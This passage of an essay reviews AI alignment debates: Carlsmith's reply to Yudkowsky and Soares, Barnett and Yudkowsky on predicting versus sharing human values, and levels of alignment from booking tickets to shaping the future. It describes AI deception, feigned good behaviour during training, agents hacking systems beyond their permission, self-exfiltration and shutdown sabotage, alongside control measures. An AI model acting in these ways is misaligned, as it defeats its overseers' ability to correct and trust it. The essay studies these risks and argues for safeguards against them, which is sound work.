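The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who criticised the book shortly before starting a job at the AI company Anthropic, agrees that if a machine optimises the far future without limit, for values that aren't exactly right, the result will probably be worth almost nothing to us. But he disagrees about what people need to build. A machine that follows instructions safely has to turn down certain actions, such as lying to its operators, resisting shutdown or seizing power, but it doesn't have to choose the future. He argues that it can turn down these actions with concepts that differ somewhat from ours.

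Carlsmith compares recognising cats in unfamiliar photographs with producing the most cat-like image possible. An image classifier can do the first reliably, even though its concept of a cat is odd enough that specially altered pictures can fool it. But an image made to get the classifier's highest score would be full of these oddities, because the search selects for them. Carlsmith thinks that refusing forbidden actions is more like recognising cats.

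He makes the same point by comparing a machine that cares about honesty with one that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour in training. The second machine might still tell the truth whenever it matters. Similarly, two friends can disagree about whether staying silent to flatter someone is a lie, and you may still trust them both.

How accurately a machine must recognise the actions it should refuse depends on how it chooses among the rest. Suppose Harriet asks a machine to make money for her without committing fraud. It considers 1,000 plans, of which ten are fraudulent, and because its idea of fraud is slightly odd, it rejects only nine of those. If it picked one of the other 991 plans at random, the chance of fraud would be about 0.1%. But it picks the most profitable plan, and if fraud pays best, that will be the one fraudulent plan it failed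 to recognise. Byrnes's assistant has the same problem if it searches hard for plans that only just pass his tests.

Carlsmith regards this danger as one of the two biggest obstacles to his approach. The other is making the prohibition strong enough to stop fraud but not so strong that the machine avoids doing business at all. He suggests making the search less dangerous. Many useful machines, such as ones that watch for suspicious behaviour, need no long-term goals. People can also restrict what a machine is able to do, which removes some fraudulent plans from the list however highly the machine rates them. He hopes that machines of intermediate ability, kept in check like this, will do much of the research needed to make their successors safe.

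Perfect values wouldn't remove the need for such restraints. If a machine wanted exactly the future that we would want after long reflection, and could easily take control, the usual argument implies that it would, because it could bring about that future more reliably than we could. The result might be wonderful, but people would have lost control for good, and Carlsmith hesitates to call even a perfectly benevolent dictator an ideal ending. Someone who ranks permanent rule by machines among the worst futures needs the machine to refuse power, however well it understands her.

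The main disagreement is therefore about what happens as machines become more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent machine to be constantly in situations unlike anything in its training, because it has so many more options. Good behaviour in weak systems would then be little evidence of how strong ones will behave. Carlsmith answers that people could increase a machine's abilities only while it has no dangerous options, then train and test it at that level before trusting it with more options. He adds that anyone who counts the strange failures of current systems as evidence should also count their many successes in new situations. That seems fair, but the successes come from systems that couldn't have taken over the world if they had tried. Carlsmith is also very worried about machines that behave well to mislead their testers, and calls it extremely dangerous to depend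 on smarter machines whose motives nobody understands.

### Knowing what people want without wanting it

A machine's knowledge of human preferences is separate from its goals. A con artist, for example, can understand an old man's hopes for his grandchildren and use that knowledge to empty his bank account. The distinction has become urgent because language models now give sensible answers to many questions about what people value.

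Years before models like GPT-4 existed, Yudkowsky and others warned that human wishes have a lot of hidden complexity. For example, someone who asks for her mother to be out of a burning building doesn't want an explosion to throw her mother out. The researcher Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that language models should change how people see this warning, because designers once had no way to write down a usable function that separates good outcomes from bad ones, and can now get something close to one by asking GPT-4. He didn't claim that Yudkowsky had expected superintelligent machines to be ignorant of human values.

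Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a superintelligent machine to predict human judgements easily. He said the complexity of wishes matters because designers have to get all of it into the machine's goals, which is a different and much less reliable process. He compared better prediction to better ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which would be useful if you could build the rest but don't remove the obstacle to building it. One of his allies added that telling a machine to ask a language model what is good solves the problem no better than telling it to ring a random telephone number and ask whoever answers. Others pointed out that this understates what the model can do. A stranger on the telephone knows nothing about the decision and would need too long an explanation, whereas a language model can be part of the machine and use all the machine's information.

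Another argument on Yudkowsky's side is that failed predictions expose a machine's false beliefs but not its bad motives. A machine with mistaken ideas about chemistry will also make mistakes in biology, and its predictions will fail. A machine that doesn't care about human welfare can be just as good at both subjects. The obvious reply is that designers can correct motives during training. For instance, a model that learns never to lie can later learn from finer feedback that it may lie to protect someone from a murderer. But designers can correct only the behaviour they see, and they can't correct a machine after it has destroyed the world. If a machine wanted something else entirely and knew that good behaviour would get it through training, it would behave well and receive no correction.

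A better grasp of human values doesn't necessarily make a machine easier to aim at them, because a machine that understands the world better also has a better grasp of the goals its designers don't want it to have. Success depends on whether training picks out the right goal more readily than the others.

Barnett was right that a designer who wants a machine to check its plans against ordinary opinion can now ask for that in a sentence, which makes proposals like Byrnes's much more practical. Yudkowsky was right that the machine must also act on the answer, and it is harder to say whether current models do. Some researchers object that because training reliably changes what a model does, nobody has good grounds for claiming that it only predicts human preferences and doesn't share them. That is a reasonable objection to confidence on either side, since a model's good behaviour is some evidence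 about its motives, but a capable model that only pretended to share our preferences would behave well too.

### Agents that exceed their permission

Imagine that a developer tests the hacking skills of a thousand copies of an AI agent. The copies are supposed to stay inside the test, but some break into another company's computers because they expect to find something there that will raise their scores.

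These agents wouldn't need a subtle theory of human welfare to know that they should leave another company's computers alone. The rule is very familiar, and current language models can explain it at length. The most likely explanation would be that the rule had too little influence on what they did when a high score was at stake. Their behaviour wouldn't prove this, because agents, like people, can also fail to apply a rule they know. The developer could ask the same agents, outside the test, whether such a break-in would be acceptable. If they said no, better information about human preferences probably wouldn't have prevented the break-in.

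A different break-in might involve ignorance of the situation rather than of what people want. Suppose the developer sets up the test wrongly, and the agents mistake a real company for part of the exercise. They could know that nobody likes to be hacked and still break in, because they think the target is imaginary.

Carlsmith mentions real language models that have deceived people, tried to copy themselves out of their developers' control or resisted shutdown. He observes that they mostly did so to pursue recognisable goals, such as completing the task, rather than strange long-term ambitions of their own, but that this could change fast. The models that sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task fit his description. These cases don't show how often agents exceed their permission in ordinary use, or what a much more capable system would do.

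Carlsmith also hopes that if a few copies of a model go wrong, the majority will help deal with them. But copies of the same model might fail together, and then a thousand of them would provide little more safety than one.

### From buying a ticket to planning the future

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes machines that align with a person's instructions, her intentions, her revealed or ideal preferences, her interests, and values. How much a machine needs to understand depends on which of these its job requires.

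A program that buys train tickets for Harriet needs very little understanding of her preferences. It needs her instruction, the ordinary assumptions behind it (she wants a seat, and she doesn't want to change trains several times to save a pound), and a short list of things it mustn't do. It can ask her about the rest. If it has a spending limit and can access only the booking site, even a serious misunderstanding will cost her only the price of a ticket. But a narrow task isn't enough to make a powerful machine safe. Copying a strawberry is also a narrow task, and the danger comes from everything the machine could do to achieve it.

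A machine that runs a town's water supply for a year needs to know much more. It can't ask about every valve, and if it stops whenever it is in doubt, people will go thirsty. So it needs a good idea of what residents would object to in many areas of life, and at least a rough sense of how to trade cost against health. It also has to recognise which decisions to leave to them, such as whether to flood a valley for a new reservoir. Gaps in people's preferences needn't be a problem at this level. If the residents are as undecided between two routes for a pipe as Clara is between two careers, either route will do, or they can vote. Current language models probably have most of the knowledge about people that such a machine would need. The models that sabotaged their own shutdown suggest that designers can't yet count on agents to act on that knowledge, so for now avoiding catastrophe at this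 level depends more on the machine's motives, and on limits that hold when those motives fail, than on learning more about preferences.

No amount of data about present preferences would be enough for a machine to decide the long-run future. It would have to settle how many people there should be, what to do about the suffering of wild animals, and whether digital minds have rights. People disagree about these questions, many have no view, and their answers will change. A machine that had perfectly satisfied the preferences of medieval Europe would have made that era's treatment of heretics permanent. Some people today might even want to make their own values permanent. Dai imagines users asking their machines to make them more faithful to a cause, and others copying them for fear of losing status, until whole groups can no longer change their minds.

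At this level, it is safest for the machine not to make the choice. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill argues that we shouldn't aim for any particular utopia, because we don't know enough about what the best future would be. He would also train machines to be very averse to risk and pay them for their work. Such a machine would prefer a reliable, modest reward to a small chance of controlling everything, even if its goals had turned out somewhat wrong.

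Leaving the future open also takes some understanding, because a machine has to recognise which of its actions would close off choices that people may later want. For instance, it must know that a drained lake can be refilled but an extinct species of fish can't be brought back.
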